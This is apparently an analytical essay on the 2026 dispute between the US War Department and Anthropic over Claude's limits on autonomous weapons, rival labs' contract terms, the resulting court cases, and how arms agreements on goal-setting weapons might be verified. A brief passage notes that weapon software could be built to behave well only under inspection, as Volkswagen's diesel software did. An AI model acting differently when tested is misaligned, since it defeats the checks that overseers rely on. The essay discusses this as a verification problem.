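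Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated for the department, gave its reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that it had demanded an approval role in operational decisions. The evidence for these claims was thin. The department did not dispute in court that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the department has it. To support the claim about an approval role, Michael cited a December 2025 meeting at which, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. If that is accurate, any commander would have found it unworkable. But Judge Rita Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond its usage terms. Michael had also written "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei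 about a draft contract on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation.

An elected government has a much better claim than a company to decide what an army's weapons are for, and this is the department's best argument. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a "veto power over the operational decisions" of the armed forces. That would be a strong reason to reject a supplier's veto in the middle of an operation, but it does little to justify punishing a supplier for saying beforehand what its product can't safely do. The department could have bought from somebody else, and Amodei had offered to help it switch.

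### What the rivals accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement on the day of Hegseth's announcement, and other companies followed in the spring.

| Supplier | Terms on autonomous weapons | What backs them up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the dispute | No lethal autonomous warfare | The contract alone |
| OpenAI | Software will not "independently direct" them where law, regulation or department policy requires human control | The contract, use only through the cloud, OpenAI's own safety software and staff |
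| Google | "Not intended for, and should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight and control | No right to veto lawful operational decisions |

OpenAI maintained in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that its arrangement was stricter than Anthropic's. In one respect it was, because OpenAI runs the models on cloud servers and can check how the department uses them. A drone that loses its link can't reach a cloud server, so OpenAI's model could hardly steer one through heavy jamming. But a headquarters could use a cloud model to draft missions for drones. The contract would forbid this only if drafting missions amounted to independently directing the weapons and some existing rule required human control. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is not the same as requiring a person to approve each mission or attack.

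The department can also rewrite its own directive. OpenAI believes its contract keeps today's standards in place even if the policy changes. Howard and Versweyveld argue in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026), based on Supreme Court precedent and the published wording, that this appears to be wrong. The issue may soon matter because the White House has ordered an update of the directive.

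Google's wording, quoted by The Next Web, at least mentions target selection. However, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told The Information that the phrase "should not be used for" has no legal force, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon ignoring protest*. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center added that "appropriate human oversight" doesn't necessarily require a person between identifying a target and the order to fire.

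The War Department eventually announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle for "lawful operational use" on its classified networks. Anthropic was by then the only major AI lab without a deal, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), although the department was still using Claude.

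This looks much like the race in the first table, except that the customer started it by setting the terms and then using other suppliers as leverage. OpenAI asked the department to offer the same terms to every lab and said publicly that Anthropic should not be designated a risk. Google quietly dropped out of a $100 million drone-swarm contest, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web. Suppliers now permit more than Anthropic did, but there appears to be no public evidence that any of their models has directed an autonomous weapon.

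Even Anthropic's terms left much of goal-setting unrestricted. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that the company has said national security agencies use Claude for operational planning. A limit on autonomous weapons does little to control software that helps people decide what a campaign should attack.

### Two courts, two answers

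The government had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August, Judge Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had denied it a fair process, and had no proper basis for one of the two designations. She added that the department may choose any supplier it likes.

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had enough evidence to conclude that Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". On 13 October, Anthropic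 asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Lin's ruling, which voided one of the two designations, remained in force.

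Both sides relied on the idea that an army needs software it can predict, which also underlies the main reply to the competitive objection. Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, worried at the May hearing that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Amodei thought Claude was too unreliable to run weapons. The department concluded that it should not depend on Anthropic, but only Amodei's conclusion would keep people in control of the weapons.

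### Can an agreement hold?

States in a race might still restrain themselves because they face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose they play the original game every year, and each retains control until it catches the other ceding it, then cedes control forever. A state that cheats scores 4 a year until the other side notices and 2 a year from then on, while a state that honors the arrangement scores 3 every year. If each year's score counts for δ times as much as the previous year's, and detection takes k years, honoring the arrangement gives a total score at least as high as cheating when δᵏ is at least ½. With δ = 0.9, the other side has to notice within six years. If it never notices, cheating always gives the higher total. An agreement therefore needs either reliable detection or a subject on which states gain little by cheating.

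The ban on blinding lasers is of the second kind. In 1995, states added a protocol to the CCW that prohibits laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. The United States, China and Russia all joined. The protocol has no inspection system, but states have largely kept to it. Armies gave up very little, because they could still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and had many other ways to disable a soldier. If goal-setting software turns out to win battles, a ban on it would be much harder to keep.

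Anti-personnel mines were more useful, and the 1997 treaty against them has a mixed record. More than 160 states joined and destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. In the winter of 2025–26, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left, citing the threat from Russia. They had been in the worst cell of the table, keeping a limit that Russia didn't observe. Most other members stayed, so a treaty without the great powers can still change what many armies do, but states are most likely to leave it when they feel threatened.

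Older rules on mines offer a more useful model. Under a 1996 CCW protocol, at least 90% of the anti-personnel mines that an army scatters from aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. These rules limit how long a weapon can stay active after its purpose has gone, and testers can measure compliance. States could set similar limits on a loitering munition's search time or number of strikes.

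### Inspecting a goal

Checking who sets a weapon's goals is far harder than counting mines. A munition that waits for an operator's approval looks identical to one that doesn't, because the difference may be a single setting. Inspectors can't tell from the wreckage after a strike whether a person chose the target.

A state has good reason to refuse inspectors access to a weapon's software, because an enemy who knew the target profile could disguise its vehicles to avoid a match. Even full access wouldn't be enough, because a trained network's goals can't be read from its weights, and the weapon's behaviour also depends on the mission loaded before use. Inspectors could instead test the weapon in simulation, but a dishonest state could prepare a version that behaves well only under inspection. Volkswagen did this with diesel cars, whose software recognised emissions tests and cut pollution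 only during them.

Cryptography can solve part of the problem. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the file changes. Inspectors who had recorded the fingerprint of an approved program could later check whether a weapon still carried that program, without reading it again. A state could also publish the fingerprint of each day's mission records. The records would stay secret, but if a strike looked like a violation, the state could disclose them and prove that it hadn't altered them since publishing the fingerprint. This would catch a government that rewrote its records afterwards, but not one that falsified them from the start, and nothing would force a government at war to disclose them.

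Agreements about visible behaviour avoid most of these difficulties. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for encounters between their warships and aircraft, including a ban on simulated attacks. Neither country had to inspect the other's ships, because each could see whether the other kept to the rules. Horowitz and Scharre have proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems. It could require the two patrol boats to keep a certain distance apart and leave their targeting radars off when near each other. Each navy could detect a breach at once but would not learn who had set the other boat's goals.
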